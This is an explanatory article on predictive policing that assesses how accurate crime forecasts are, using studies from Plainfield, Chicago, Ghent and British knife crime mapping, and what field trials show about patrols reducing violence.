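An unbiased count of past shootings helps a patrol commander only if it indicates where the next ones are likely. Published accuracy figures for crime forecasts range from under 1 percent to more than 90 percent. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers measured and how rare the crimes were, so the figures are a weaker guide to the quality of the models than they seem.

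### Measuring accuracy when violence is rare

In the imaginary city of 4,400 cells, police record violence in 10 cells on a given day. The base rate, meaning the share of all cells and periods considered in which the event occurs, is then 0.23 percent. A model has ranked the cells by risk, and two of the 10 violent cells are in its top 20 and six are in its top 220.

The hit rate, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of crimes that fell in the flagged area (or the share of cells with a crime that were flagged). Precision is the share of flagged cells where a crime followed. *Comparing XAI techniques for interpreting short-term burglary predictions at micro-places* defines the prediction accuracy index, or PAI, as the hit rate divided by the share of the area flagged. Choosing cells at random would give a PAI of about 1. Plain accuracy is the share of all cells, flagged or not,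 that the forecast got right.

| | Flag nothing | Flag the top 20 cells | Flag the top 220 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Precision | none flagged | 10% | 2.7% |
| PAI | none flagged | 44 | 12 |
| Plain accuracy | 99.8% | 99.4% | 95.0% |

The last two columns describe the same model on the same day, with a shorter and a longer list. Both the 60 percent that a vendor might quote and the 2.7 percent that a critic might quote are correct. Plain accuracy is the worst measure, because the forecast that flags nothing scores highest.

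Announcements of new models still report plain accuracy. Inderscience (2026), an academic publisher, reported that a model tested on data from Los Angeles, Seattle and other American cities predicted robberies with 86.3 percent accuracy, against 83.2 percent for its strongest competitor. The summary does not give the base rate. If fewer than 13.7 percent of the test cases contained a robbery, a forecast of no robberies anywhere would have been more accurate than either model.

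Researchers often prefer the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which does not depend on the length of the list. The curve plots the hit rate against the share of crime-free cells wrongly flagged, as the list grows from no cells to the whole city. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen cell with a crime has a higher score than a randomly chosen cell without one. Guessing gives 50 percent and a perfect ranking gives 100 percent.

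An AUC of 90 percent, though high, does not measure how well a model does at the very top of its ranking, which is the only part that patrols use. In the imaginary city, 4,390 cells have no violence that day. A typical violent cell would rank above 90 percent of them, but about 439 quiet cells would still rank above it. A department with patrols for 20 cells could miss all the violence with such a model, or it could catch a good deal of it.

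In *A Discussion of Current Crime Forecasting Indices*, White, Hunt and Green (2023) review four measures designed for hot spot maps, including the PAI, and argue for combining them with other measures. For a police department, the most useful pair is probably the hit rate and the precision at the number of cells it can patrol. The most important comparison is between the forecast and a simple alternative, such as a map of last year's crimes.

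### Robbery and assault in Plainfield

Checking the forecasts of a system in use is difficult because patrols may prevent the crimes it predicts. If officers visit a flagged cell and no crime occurs, either the forecast was wrong or the visit prevented the crime. This was less of a problem in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, because its police hardly used the software they bought. They paid $20,500 for the first year of PredPol, later renamed Geolitica. Officials told reporters that they had never used it to direct patrols, and that the 129 recorded visits to predicted locations were coincidences.

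The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compares the city's forecasts with its crime reports from 25 February to 18 December 2018. The reporters left out the predictions that officers had visited, leaving 23,631. They counted a prediction as correct if police recorded a crime of the predicted type inside the box during the shift, which lasted 11 hours and 15 minutes. They also enlarged the boxes from 500 to 600 feet on each side to allow for imprecise addresses.

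| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Crimes recorded | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes captured by a prediction | 20 (14%) | 8 (7%) |
| Predictions followed by a matching crime | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The 20 robberies and assaults matched 32 predictions, because some boxes overlapped. Across all the offences it forecast, the software captured 34 of 336 crimes, or 10 percent.

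Geolitica did not respond to the findings or to repeated requests for comment. SoundThinking, which was taking over its customers, replied that it had not bought the prediction model's source code and had no interest in it. When police in Elgin, Illinois, a city about twice Plainfield's size, had earlier questioned the forecasts, Geolitica replied that they might not work well in places with little crime, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023).

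A success rate of 0.6 percent is very low, but any rate would have been low because the software made far more predictions than there were crimes. It issued about 19 predictions of robbery or assault a day in a city that recorded one such crime every two days. Even if each of the 139 crimes had fallen inside exactly one predicted box, the success rate would have been only 2.4 percent. If police knew of only half the robberies and assaults, and the other half followed the same pattern, including the unreported crimes would raise the rate only to about 1.1 percent.

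The Markup's conclusion that the software did "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map" seems too harsh, given its own numbers. Plainfield covers about 6 square miles, enough for roughly 465 boxes measuring 600 feet on a side. Over 297 days of 11-hour shifts, that makes about 295,000 combinations of box and shift, and the 5,722 predictions flagged no more than 2 percent of them. Random predictions would have matched about 3 of the 139 robberies and assaults. The software's predictions matched 20, so its PAI was about 7.

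Doing better than random guessing is a low standard, however. Elgin's police chief wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience. The Markup did not compare Geolitica with a simple count of past robberies, so the Plainfield data cannot show whether the algorithm improved on such a count. Based on those data, an officer sent to one of these boxes would almost never have found a robbery or assault there.

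### The Chicago study

In 2022 Victor Rotaru and colleagues, most of them at the University of Chicago, published a model that news reports widely described as 90 percent accurate. They divided Chicago into tiles about 1,000 feet (300 metres) across. They fitted the model to three years of the city's records of violent crime (homicide, assault and battery) and property crime, then tested it on the period that followed. Their algorithm searches for pairs of tiles where events in one help predict later events in the other, even if the two are miles apart, and combines these links into a forecast for each tile.

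The model predicts about a week ahead whether a tile will have a crime on a given day, and the researchers counted a prediction as correct if the crime occurred within a day of the predicted date. The 90 percent figure is the average AUC, not the share of predictions that came true. For violent crime in Chicago, the typical AUC was 87 percent, and at the most favourable cutoff 46 percent of the predictions of violence were correct. Overall accuracy for violence was 94 percent, but police recorded violence on only 7.7 percent of the tile-days in the study, so a model that never predicted violence would have been right about 92 percent of the time.

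No police department was using the model when *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024) examined the debate around it. Rotaru and his co-authors presented it partly as a tool for auditing the police. When they simulated a 10 percent rise in crime, the model predicted about 15 percent more arrests in the better-off parts of Chicago and more than 30 percent fewer in the rest of the city. Real records showed a similar pattern. Between late winter and summer, crime rose by roughly the same proportion in rich and poor neighbourhoods, but arrests per crime rose in the rich ones and fell elsewhere.

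The researchers' explanation is that police are short of officers and give priority to wealthier areas when crime increases. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* recounts that they used this finding to argue for distributing patrols according to need. The arrest pattern gives some support to their explanation, but the study had no data on where officers were. Arrests per crime could also fall in poor areas in summer for other reasons, such as a change in the kinds of crime or in witnesses' willingness to help.

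### Why Plainfield and Chicago do not contradict each other

The two studies addressed different questions about crimes with very different base rates. In Plainfield, the chance that a given box had a robbery or aggravated assault during a given shift was about 1 in 2,100. In the Chicago study, the chance that a given tile had a violent crime on a given day was about 1 in 13.

Several choices produced that gap. Battery, which the Chicago data included, is far more common than robbery or aggravated assault. A tile 1,000 feet across has nearly three times the area of a 600-foot box, and a day is twice as long as a shift. The Chicago researchers also dropped tiles where police recorded crime on fewer than 5 percent of days, partly to save computing time. This removed the quiet places where almost every alarm would have been false.

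The base rate affects precision directly:

precision = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The false alarm rate is the share of crime-free cells that the model flags. The Chicago researchers reported a typical hit rate of 78 percent with a false alarm rate of just under 20 percent. At Chicago's base rate, those figures give a precision of about 25 percent. At Plainfield's base rate, they give 0.2 percent, which is worse than Geolitica's 0.6 percent. Violence is so rare in Plainfield that false alarms in a fifth of the crime-free cells would far outnumber the correct predictions.

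A high AUC in Chicago and a tiny success rate in Plainfield could come from equally good models. Nobody has run both models on the same data, and the Chicago model may well be better. But its AUC does not mean an officer sent to a flagged tile would find violence there nine times out of ten.

### Forecasts twelve hours ahead

The strongest recent test at the scale of a single patrol shift is *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting* (Albors Zumel, Tizzoni and Campedelli, 2025). The researchers used records from 2019 to 2023 for Baltimore, Chicago, Los Angeles and Philadelphia. They divided each city into cells of 0.2 square kilometres (about 450 metres on each side) and the data into 12-hour periods. They chose crimes that are more likely to be reported (burglary, vehicle theft, assault, homicide and robbery) and left out drug offences.

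Their model combines the two neural network designs described earlier, a convolutional network and an LSTM. It treats crime over the past two days or two weeks as frames of a video and predicts the next frame. It also uses mobile phone data on visits to shops, restaurants, stations and other places, and census figures on residents' age, race, income and education. PredPol left out some of this information, although location conveys it indirectly. The version with all of these inputs performed best overall, but only modestly better than the version with crime records alone.

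In all four cities, the model flagged more than 65 percent of the cell-periods that had a crime, while two simpler methods, logistic regression and random forests, flagged fewer than 30 percent. But the model's precision was below 10 percent in every city, so more than nine in ten alarms were false. Precision was even lower for violent crime alone. Because 98 to 99.4 percent of all cell-periods had no crime of any of the five types, a precision of several percent is much better than chance, but it is still a poor basis for sending a patrol.

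When Albors Zumel and colleagues raised the cutoff for an alarm, the hit rate dropped sharply and precision barely improved. Their test was somewhat generous because they kept only blocks of the city and periods with at least two crimes. The share of false alarms would probably be higher on quiet nights.

If an alarm also counts as correct when the crime happens in a neighbouring cell, the share of correct alarms rises to about half. The researchers justify this standard by noting that an officer can walk to the next cell in five to eight minutes. But a cell and its eight neighbours cover 1.8 square kilometres, which is a large area to patrol. If crimes were spread evenly, a randomly chosen block of nine cells would have a 5 to 17 percent chance of containing a crime in a given period, depending on the city. The model does much better than that, though its improvement over chance is smaller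 than the 50 percent figure alone suggests.

Albors Zumel and colleagues do not recommend using their model to direct police. They warn that so many false alarms could lead to unjustified over-policing of some areas, and that even very sophisticated algorithms cannot achieve both high recall and high precision at this scale. They did not compare their model with a self-exciting model like PredPol, so the study does not establish which approach is better. Its main value is in showing that a modern neural network, even with rich data from four large cities, is still far from predicting individual incidents.

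### Larger cells and longer periods

Precision improves quickly when the forecast becomes less specific. Khalfa and Hardyns (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning-Based Crime Predictions Across Micro-Geographic Units*, forecast crime in Ghent, Belgium, a month at a time, using a method that combines many decision trees. They fitted it on police records from 2013 to 2017 and tested it on 2018. For each cell size, they flagged the riskiest 5 percent of the city. The results for battery in square cells were:

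| Side of the cell | Share of cells with a battery that the model flagged | Share of flagged cells where a battery followed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | 66% | 3% |
| 200 metres | 48% | 30% |
| 300 metres | 42% | 52% |
| 500 metres | 33% | 82% |

The method and the underlying crimes are the same in every row. Larger cells raise precision mainly because a big square in a busy district is likely to have at least one battery in a month, regardless of the model. A forecast that is right 82 percent of the time at this scale is little help to an officer deciding where to patrol on a particular night. Hexagonal cells performed almost exactly like square ones.

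Accuracy also varied by type of crime. In hexagons of 0.09 square kilometres, close to the size of those on the British knife crime map, the model flagged 42 percent of the cells where a battery occurred (the hit rate), and 51 percent of its flags were right (the precision). For aggressive theft, which is closer to robbery, the hit rate was 68 percent but the precision only 12 percent. These thefts were more concentrated than batteries, which raised the hit rate, but also rarer, which lowered precision. A department's choice of measure would therefore determine which crime the model seemed to forecast better.

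At the scale of whole neighbourhoods, violence is quite predictable even without crime history. *Predicting neighborhood-level violence from features of the physical and social environment* reports highly accurate predictions of violent crime and gun violence in Cleveland, using only 55 features of census tracts, such as the density of roads, rented homes and commercial buildings. This result is useful for deciding where to invest in housing, lighting or youth services over several years, but it does not mean that anyone can predict the next shooting.

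All of these scores also measure forecasts against police records, which leave out unreported crimes. If an assault in a flagged cell goes unreported, the forecast counts as wrong, and if the assault happens in an unflagged cell, the miss isn't counted. Jiang, Liberatore and Preece (2026), in *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing*, deleted records from Chicago's data for 2022 to 2024 to see how gaps affect a neural network's errors. They divided each neighbourhood's false alarms and missed crimes among ethnic groups in proportion to their share of its population.

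Deleting records from Black-majority communities caused the largest shifts. The model then produced fewer false alarms affecting Black residents but missed more of the crimes near them. The Bogotá simulation showed the same under-protection in districts with low reporting rates. Jiang and colleagues measured errors in predictions, not what patrols did, and used Chicago to illustrate their method. Even so, a department that tests a model on the same incomplete records used to train it may see equal accuracy everywhere, even when the model performs much worse in some neighbourhoods than in others.

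### The British knife crime map

The largest official project of this kind is the Home Office's map of knife crime across England and Wales, which divides the two countries into about 1.46 million hexagons of 0.1 square kilometres each. The Home Office reports that all the knife crime recorded in 2024–25 fell in under 2.5 percent of the hexagons.

The map records past offences and does not forecast new ones. Police use it much as they use any hot spot map. In April 2026 the UK government announced £26.25 million for 27 forces whose areas account for 90 percent of knife crime. According to its *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations*, the money will support patrols, CCTV, live facial recognition and knife arches (walk-through metal detectors). The government has provisionally allocated a further £15 million to better mapping, including with AI.

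The announcement says that police can now pinpoint "the specific streets and times when knife crime occurs". A hexagon of this size is about 340 metres across, so in a dense city it will usually contain several streets. The announcement also says that most knife crime recurs on the same streets "over and over again", which is a much stronger claim than the 2.5 percent figure supports.

### What 2.5 percent of the hexagons means

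There are far more hexagons than crimes, so the figure is weaker evidence of concentration than it seems. The Home Office's *Protecting lives, building hope* (2026), the government's plan to halve knife crime in a decade, gives 55,149 recorded offences for the year to September 2024 and 50,430 for the year to September 2025. The total for 2024–25 falls between these, so 52,500 is a reasonable estimate. Even if each crime had occurred in a different hexagon, only 3.6 percent of hexagons would have had one.

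If the crimes fell completely at random, a few would share a hexagon by chance. The expected share of hexagons with at least one crime is

1 − exp(−52,500 / 1,460,000) = 3.5 percent

The lower annual total gives 3.4 percent and the higher gives 3.7 percent. The official figure of under 2.5 percent is therefore slightly below what chance would produce.

Part of the remaining difference exists because most of England and Wales is countryside. If knife crime could happen only in the most built-up 5 percent of hexagons (about 73,000) and were scattered at random among them, it would occur in about 37,400 hexagons, or 2.6 percent of the map. The headline figure could therefore arise almost entirely because knife crime happens in towns and cities, even if no streets within them were more dangerous than others.

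The figure also does not show that most offences are repeats. If the affected share was close to 2.5 percent, about 36,500 hexagons were affected, averaging 1.4 crimes each. At most 32,000 of the 52,500 crimes, or 61 percent, could then have shared a hexagon with another crime that year, and only if every hexagon with a repeat had exactly two. If the worst hexagons had more crimes than that, more of the others must have had just one. For example, the totals would be the same if 1,000 hexagons had 17 crimes each and 35,500 had one, in which case two-thirds of the offences would have been the only one in their hexagon.

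Knife crime is still unlikely to be spread evenly. According to the plan, three police forces, covering London, the West Midlands and Greater Manchester, account for 43 percent of it, and research on other kinds of violence finds strong clustering at much smaller scales. In Ghent, Khalfa and Hardyns found that half of all battery incidents fell in 2.5 percent of map hexagons, each covering 0.09 square kilometres. They also adjusted one of their measures of concentration to account for having more places than crimes, which is the problem with the British figure.

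The number of hexagons with many offences would be better evidence. If knife crime were scattered at random across the whole map, only about 11 hexagons would have three or more offences in a year. If it were scattered at random over only the built-up 5 percent, about 65 would have five or more. If the real map has many hundreds of hexagons with five or more, chance and city boundaries cannot explain them.

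A patrol plan based on last year's map is useful only if the same hexagons stay dangerous. One way to test this is to take the hexagons with five or more offences in one year and count their offences in the next. If chance alone had put them at the top, they would average about 0.7 offences the following year. An average of four or five would be strong evidence of lasting hot spots. Checking only whether a hexagon has another offence the next year is too weak a test, because about half the hexagons in the built-up 5 percent would have at least one offence in any year by chance alone. The April announcement doesn't include the counts needed for either test.

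### The plan to predict crime by 2030

A separate research programme, the Concentrations of Crime Data Challenge, aims to forecast crime. The UK government launched it in August 2025 with an initial £4 million and wants an interactive map that can "detect, track and predict" crime across England and Wales by 2030. According to the government's *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike*, the map is to draw on data from police, councils and social services, including criminal records and the behaviour of known offenders. Unlike the present map of offences, it would therefore combine place-based forecasting with information about individuals.

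UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public body, commissioned and funds four initial projects. Its *How can we use the power of data to make streets safer?* describes research on crime hot spots, networks of offenders and the influence of online behaviour on street violence. The teams also have to find ways to share sensitive data between agencies, and one of their first tasks is to identify gaps in the data.

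Prototypes were due by April 2026. The government's knife crime announcement that month listed £5.5 million for technology projects funded through UKRI but did not mention the prototypes. In October 2026, Jiang and colleagues still described Britain as planning to use AI to forecast crime. The launch documents set a date for the system but no target for its hit rate or precision.

Such a target would be hard for daily forecasts to meet because the base rate is so low. England and Wales record about 144 knife crimes a day. Suppose a model correctly identified in advance the 36,500 hexagons that would have a knife crime at some point in the year, and flagged all of them every day. It would capture every offence, but only about one flagged hexagon in 250 would have a knife crime on any given day.

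## Whether forecasting reduces violent crime

Whether forecasting reduces violent crime depends on how well the forecast identifies dangerous places and how much violence patrols prevent there. Even an accurate forecast can achieve nothing if the attacks happen anyway or move to the next street. Patrols can still reduce violence when the forecast is wrong on most days, as long as they prevent some attacks in the flagged places over a year. Judging the software itself also requires comparing its results with those of a plain map of last year's hot spots.

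Suppose a city has 1,000 serious violent crimes a year. Of these, 100 would occur in the map cells that had the most crime last year, and 120 in the cells that a software forecast ranks highest. If patrols prevent a quarter of the crimes wherever they go, following last year's map prevents 25 crimes and following the forecast prevents 30. The software adds only five of those 30, because patrols would have prevented 25 without it.

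Much of the published evidence cannot separate the effect of forecasting from the effects of ordinary patrols and other influences on crime. After Atlanta's police tried PredPol in two zones in 2013, crime fell by 8 percent in one and 9 percent in the other, and rose in the zones without it, according to R Street Institute. Crime in two zones can diverge from the rest of a city for many reasons, and ordinary hot spot patrols might have reduced it as much. Lee, Bradford and Posch reviewed 161 studies for *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024) and put only six in their strongest category, which required a field test that also checked whether crime had moved elsewhere.

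Five field trials are the most informative:

| Trial | Crimes counted | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Property crime | Patrols in places chosen by an algorithm or by an analyst |
| Kent | Property crime and criminal damage | Accuracy of an algorithm and an analyst, without patrols |
| Shreveport | Property crime | Patrols guided by a forecast or by a map of recent crime |
| Philadelphia | Property crime, then violence | Three kinds of patrol in forecast areas, or ordinary policing |
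| Pittsburgh | Serious violence | Extra patrols in high-risk cells, or none |

Only the Philadelphia and Pittsburgh trials tested whether patrols reduced violence.

### Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and colleagues ran the Los Angeles trial in three police divisions, for a total of 510 test days. Each day, they randomly assigned officers patrol boxes chosen by either PredPol's self-exciting model or a crime analyst, and the officers did not know which they had. They reported that patrols guided by the model reduced burglary, car theft and theft from cars by an average of 7.4 percent, while patrols guided by analysts had no significant effect.

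The researchers got the 7.4 percent figure by relating each day's crime count to the minutes officers spent in the boxes, not by comparing the two kinds of day. On algorithm days, each extra 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime in the division, or 4.3 fewer a week out of 58 at average patrol levels. But the researchers randomized only which boxes officers got, not how long they stayed. Officers visited the boxes when they had time between calls, and they probably had less time on days with a lot of crime. Days with less patrolling could therefore have had more crime even if the patrols prevented nothing.

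The algorithm's advantage over the analysts is also uncertain. Every 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with 0.98 fewer crimes on algorithm days and 0.47 fewer on analyst days, with standard errors of 0.43 and 0.51 respectively. The difference between the two reductions is 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.67, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than 40 percent of the time. CrimeSolutions nevertheless describes the difference as statistically significant, and CEBCP, the George Mason University centre that rates policing research, classes the study as "very rigorous" and the practice as "effective".

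Comparing total crime on algorithm days and analyst days is a fairer test. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 of the target crimes over 62 algorithm days and 347 over 62 analyst days. In North Hollywood, the daily averages were 8.7 on algorithm days and 8.9 on analyst days. These counts show no clear benefit from the algorithm, but they leave out shifts without a full set of twenty boxes, and daily variation could hide a real difference of a few percent.

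The reported effect is also large for such small boxes. In the Southwest division, on days when officers patrolled the analyst's boxes, the algorithm's boxes contained only 4.7 percent of the crime. Even if patrols had prevented all of it, more than a third of a 7.4 percent reduction would have had to come from outside the boxes, unless the boxes held a larger share of crime in the other divisions. Mohler and colleagues suggest that an offender who sees an officer may avoid committing crimes for hours, which would reduce crime elsewhere too. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

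PredPol's founders, Mohler and Brantingham, were two of the paper's seven authors, and three others sat on the company's board of advisors, as the paper discloses. The remaining two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. These ties are a good reason to want an independent replication, although they do not make the result wrong.

R Street Institute credits two trials, one of them in Kent, with a modest reduction in crime. But officers in Kent never received the predictions, so that trial could measure only their accuracy, not their effect on crime. The areas the algorithm flagged captured 1.4 to 1.7 times as much crime as those the analyst chose.

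### Shreveport

The 2012 trial in Shreveport came closest to testing whether a forecast does better than an ordinary crime map. Three police districts received maps of blocks where the department's own model predicted property crime over the next month. Three matched districts received maps of recent property crime, and both groups had money for overtime patrols. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, RAND, 2014) found no statistically significant difference in crime between the two groups.

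The trial had only six districts, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. Police in the forecast districts also did not follow the plan. Commanders never held the monthly meetings planned to agree on tactics, and the hours worked each month fell by more than 60 percent over the trial.

In the first four months, when officers worked the most hours, property crime in two of the forecast districts fell by 35 percent compared with their controls. Those districts shared a commander who picked motivated officers, assigned a dedicated supervisor and had the officers question people about local burglaries and thefts. The drop may reflect that effort, or it may be a chance result in one part of the data. It is weak evidence that the forecast reduced crime, since the third district had the same kind of map and showed no significant change.

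### Philadelphia

In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tested different ways of responding to a forecast. They used HunchLab, which SoundThinking bought in 2018 and developed into ResourceRouter. Every day, the software chose three cells in each police district for an eight-hour shift. The researchers randomly divided twenty districts into four equal groups. In the first group, officers were told about the cells at roll call. In the second, they also had a dedicated marked car, and in the third, a dedicated unmarked car. The fourth group policed as usual.

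The researchers had no financial stake in the software, although one of them was the deputy police commissioner in charge of patrols. Officers could not stay inside cells the size of a city block, so the researchers also counted crimes in the adjacent cells.

In the three months devoted to property crime, areas with marked cars had 31 percent fewer crimes than the control areas, but the data are compatible with anything from 73 percent fewer crimes to 78 percent more. On his project page, *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, Ratcliffe puts the benefit at about three fewer crimes per district over that period.

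In the three months devoted to violence, areas under every kind of patrol had more crimes than the control areas: 56 percent more where officers only heard about the cells, 24 percent more with marked cars and 4 percent more with unmarked cars. None of these differences was statistically significant. The National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), a record of a workshop at which Ratcliffe spoke, summarises the result as no difference in violent crime rates. That summary is too strong, because the trial could not have detected a difference of realistic size.

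### Why small trials miss real effects

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect that really exists. In Philadelphia, the control areas had 24 violent crimes in total, across five districts and 92 evenings. If marked cars had prevented a quarter of the violence in similar areas, those areas would have had about 18. Crime counts vary by chance, and the difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of

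√(24 + 18) = 6.5

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard deviations, or about 13 crimes here. The expected difference is only six, so the trial would have had about a 15 percent chance of detecting the effect of patrols that prevented a quarter of the violence. In about one in six such trials, the patrolled areas would have recorded more violence than the control areas. The increases in Philadelphia are therefore poor evidence that patrols made violence worse.

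The number of crimes needed rises steeply as the effect gets smaller. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it, a trial with two equal groups needs roughly:

| Share of violence that patrols prevent | Crimes needed in the control areas | Time needed at Philadelphia's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47 | 6 months |
| 25% | 220 | 2.3 years |
| 10% | 1,490 | 16 years |

These figures are optimistic because they account only for chance differences between areas, and real districts also differ in lasting ways. Taylor, Ratcliffe and Fisher later examined four alternative designs for the property crime trial and found only one had acceptable statistical power. That design used larger patrol areas, which would lose some of the precision the software is supposed to offer.

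Pittsburgh's trial had more statistical power because it lasted a year and concentrated on the riskiest cells. The patrolled cells had about 71 serious violent crimes, compared with 95 in the others. By the same rough method, chance would produce a gap that large in either direction about 6 percent of the time, though the researchers' analysis found the reduction statistically significant. Trials of this size usually reach significance only when the measured effect is large, so the true reduction may well be smaller than the measured 25 percent.

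### Patrols at known hot spots

The evidence that patrols prevent violence comes mainly from research on hot spots policing, most of which used no forecasting software. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite a 2012 review in which 80 percent of police interventions at hot spots produced noteworthy reductions in crime and disorder. This figure doesn't measure how large the reductions were, but it covers many more trials than the research on forecasts does.

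The best-known trial on violence took place in Philadelphia several years before the HunchLab experiment. Researchers ranked the city's hot spots by the number of crimes in the previous three years, giving the most recent year the most weight, and selected the 120 they would study. An analyst could do this ranking in a spreadsheet. New officers patrolled 60 of the hot spots on foot for 16 hours a day, five days a week. According to Mohler and colleagues, those places had 23 percent fewer crimes than the other 60. Later studies of foot patrols in Kansas City, Missouri, and Newark, New Jersey, also found significant reductions in serious violence.

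Weisburd and colleagues reviewed patrols across large areas in *Can increasing preventive patrol in large geographic areas reduce crime* (2024) and concluded that patrols work better the more they concentrate on specific places and times. This supports the aim of place-based forecasting, but a plain hot spot map can also show police where and when violence is common.

The kind and amount of patrol also matter. In the Los Angeles trial, officers spent an average of 31 minutes a day in each box, compared with 16 hours of foot patrol in Philadelphia. Pittsburgh's results suggest that short visits can work, but only its foot patrols, not its car patrols, were linked to a significant reduction. A department that has officers drive past the cells a forecast flags cannot assume it will get the results of a foot patrol trial.

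### Whether violence moves to nearby streets

If a patrol prevents 20 assaults on one block but causes eight more on the surrounding blocks, the net reduction is 12. Criminologists call this shift in crime displacement. A patrol can also reduce crime on neighbouring streets, an effect known as diffusion of benefits, because offenders who do not know exactly where the patrols are may avoid those streets too.

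Mohler and colleagues review research suggesting that displacement is usually incomplete and that patrols still reduce crime overall. The Philadelphia foot patrol researchers estimated that their patrols prevented 53 violent crimes after allowing for displacement. In Pittsburgh, there was no evidence that violence moved to adjacent areas. In the 2017 research mentioned earlier, displacement more than cancelled out the benefit, but mainly for property crime. Patrols therefore probably prevent some violence rather than just moving it.

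This conclusion is less certain than the evidence for reductions inside hot spots, because displacement is harder to detect. Suppose patrols prevent 24 violent crimes in their target cells, and the surrounding cells normally have 300. If all 24 crimes moved to the surrounding cells, the count there would rise to 324. The difference between two counts of that size has a standard deviation of about 25, so even complete displacement would be difficult to distinguish from chance. Some crimes may also move outside the area researchers measure, or to a later hour.

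The Los Angeles design had the advantage that Mohler and colleagues counted crime across whole divisions, so a burglary that moved from a patrolled box to another street in the same division was not mistaken for a reduction in crime.

### What the forecast adds to a map

Comparing crime counts in a trial is a very inefficient way to find out whether forecasting software is better than a map. In the imaginary city, 975 violent crimes would still occur if police used the map and 970 if they used the forecast. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small, the trial would need about 610,000 violent crimes in each group, roughly half the number police record in the United States in a year.

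A more practical approach is to compare the two lists directly, by counting the violence in the places each one selects before any patrols go there. The silent tests in Los Angeles and Kent did this for property crime, and the algorithm beat both the analysts and maps of the past three or seven days. Those results do not show whether it would also beat a map of the past year.

Much of the algorithm's advantage seems to have come from using a longer history. In the Southwest division, 97 percent of its boxes stayed on the list the next day, and 62 percent remained after thirty days. For the analyst, who tended to chase recent clusters, the figures were 27 and 3 percent. A map based on a year of records would also favour places with long-standing problems. Mohler and colleagues point to earlier tests on past data, including one on homicide, in which statistical models beat long-term hot spot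 maps. Those tests suggest that recent events add some information, but they do not show how much more violence patrols would prevent by using it.

At the National Academies workshop, Ratcliffe cited a Swedish study in which adding facts about places and residents made forecasts more accurate, although past crimes alone did "a really good job". In Pittsburgh, police patrolled both chronic hot spots, chosen from a 12-month average, and temporary ones that a model expected to flare up. Violence fell by a larger percentage in the temporary hot spots, but patrols prevented more crimes in the chronic ones. These results are some evidence that forecasts can find places worth patrolling that a 12-month average would miss. They also suggest that a department with few officers should patrol the chronic hot spots first.

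### The advocates' case

Supporters of forecasting argue that police have too few officers to be everywhere, so someone has to choose where they go. The R Street Institute says forecasting obviously appeals to understaffed departments because it helps them use limited patrol time well. Ratcliffe adds that without a forecast, a sergeant would send extra officers wherever trouble seems likely. Such hunches have their own biases, and nobody outside the station can inspect them.

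They also argue that residents of violent neighbourhoods have the most to gain. Ratcliffe told the workshop that more than half of Philadelphia's shooting victims were shot within two blocks of home, and that over 90 percent of victims were not white. In the two weeks after a shooting, another one within 400 feet was 33 percent more likely than expected. Ratcliffe sees this as an opportunity for police to protect communities they have historically served badly. On this view, long-term investment in education and in reducing poverty is also necessary, but it will not prevent next month's shootings.

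The evidence supports much of this argument. Violence is concentrated, and patrols focused on small areas can reduce it. In Pittsburgh, the number of Black and other non-white victims of serious violence fell by about 40 percent in the patrolled hot spots compared with the others. This result bears directly on the advocates' claim about who benefits, but it comes from one trial with a modest number of crimes.

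The evidence that police need forecasting software to reduce violent crime is much weaker. If a block normally has a 1 percent chance of a shooting in two weeks, a 33 percent increase raises it to about 1.3 percent. Ratcliffe acknowledged that the project behind the 33 percent figure did not prevent repeat shootings, mainly because police lacked resources.

Unproductive patrols also matter more when a department is short of officers. Each marked car in the Philadelphia experiment usually took two officers away from other work for eight hours a day. Over 90 days that is 1,440 officer-hours, or about 480 for each property crime prevented, if the estimate of three crimes per district is right. If the cars had prevented a quarter of the violence in their areas, each violent crime prevented would have taken about 1,200 officer-hours. That might be worthwhile to prevent a shooting, but a department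 would have to compare it with what the same officers could do on foot at a corner with a long record of violence.

Ratcliffe's comparison with the sergeant is fair, and a forecast built on good records may well be better than a hunch. But a map of last year's shootings is also more consistent than a hunch, costs almost nothing and is easier for residents to check.

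## Fair distribution of patrols and of their costs

Patrols that reduce shootings can still be unfair, because they may protect some people while burdening others. An officer who walks around a block for fifteen minutes and talks to shopkeepers gives residents some protection and hardly burdens them. If the officer spends those minutes searching teenagers instead, the visit may still deter an attack, but most of the teenagers will have been carrying nothing illegal.

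An extra patrol can therefore be a benefit or a burden, depending on what officers do when they arrive. In the Pittsburgh trial, officers made four arrests in more than 24,000 patrols. In London, police searches are routine. According to the Greater London Authority's *Largest ever research project*, the Metropolitan Police carried out 149,299 searches in one recent year. Officers were looking for weapons in 19,054 of them and found 1,860, about one for every ten weapons searches.

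### Four standards of fairness

A police department could try to meet any of four standards of fairness. Demographic parity requires that groups receive equal levels of policing, whatever their crime rates. Proportionality to crime requires that each area's share of police match its share of crime. Equal protection of victims requires that residents of every area face the same risk of violence once patrols are in place. Equal rates of fruitless stops requires that officers be no more likely to stop an innocent person in one area than in another.

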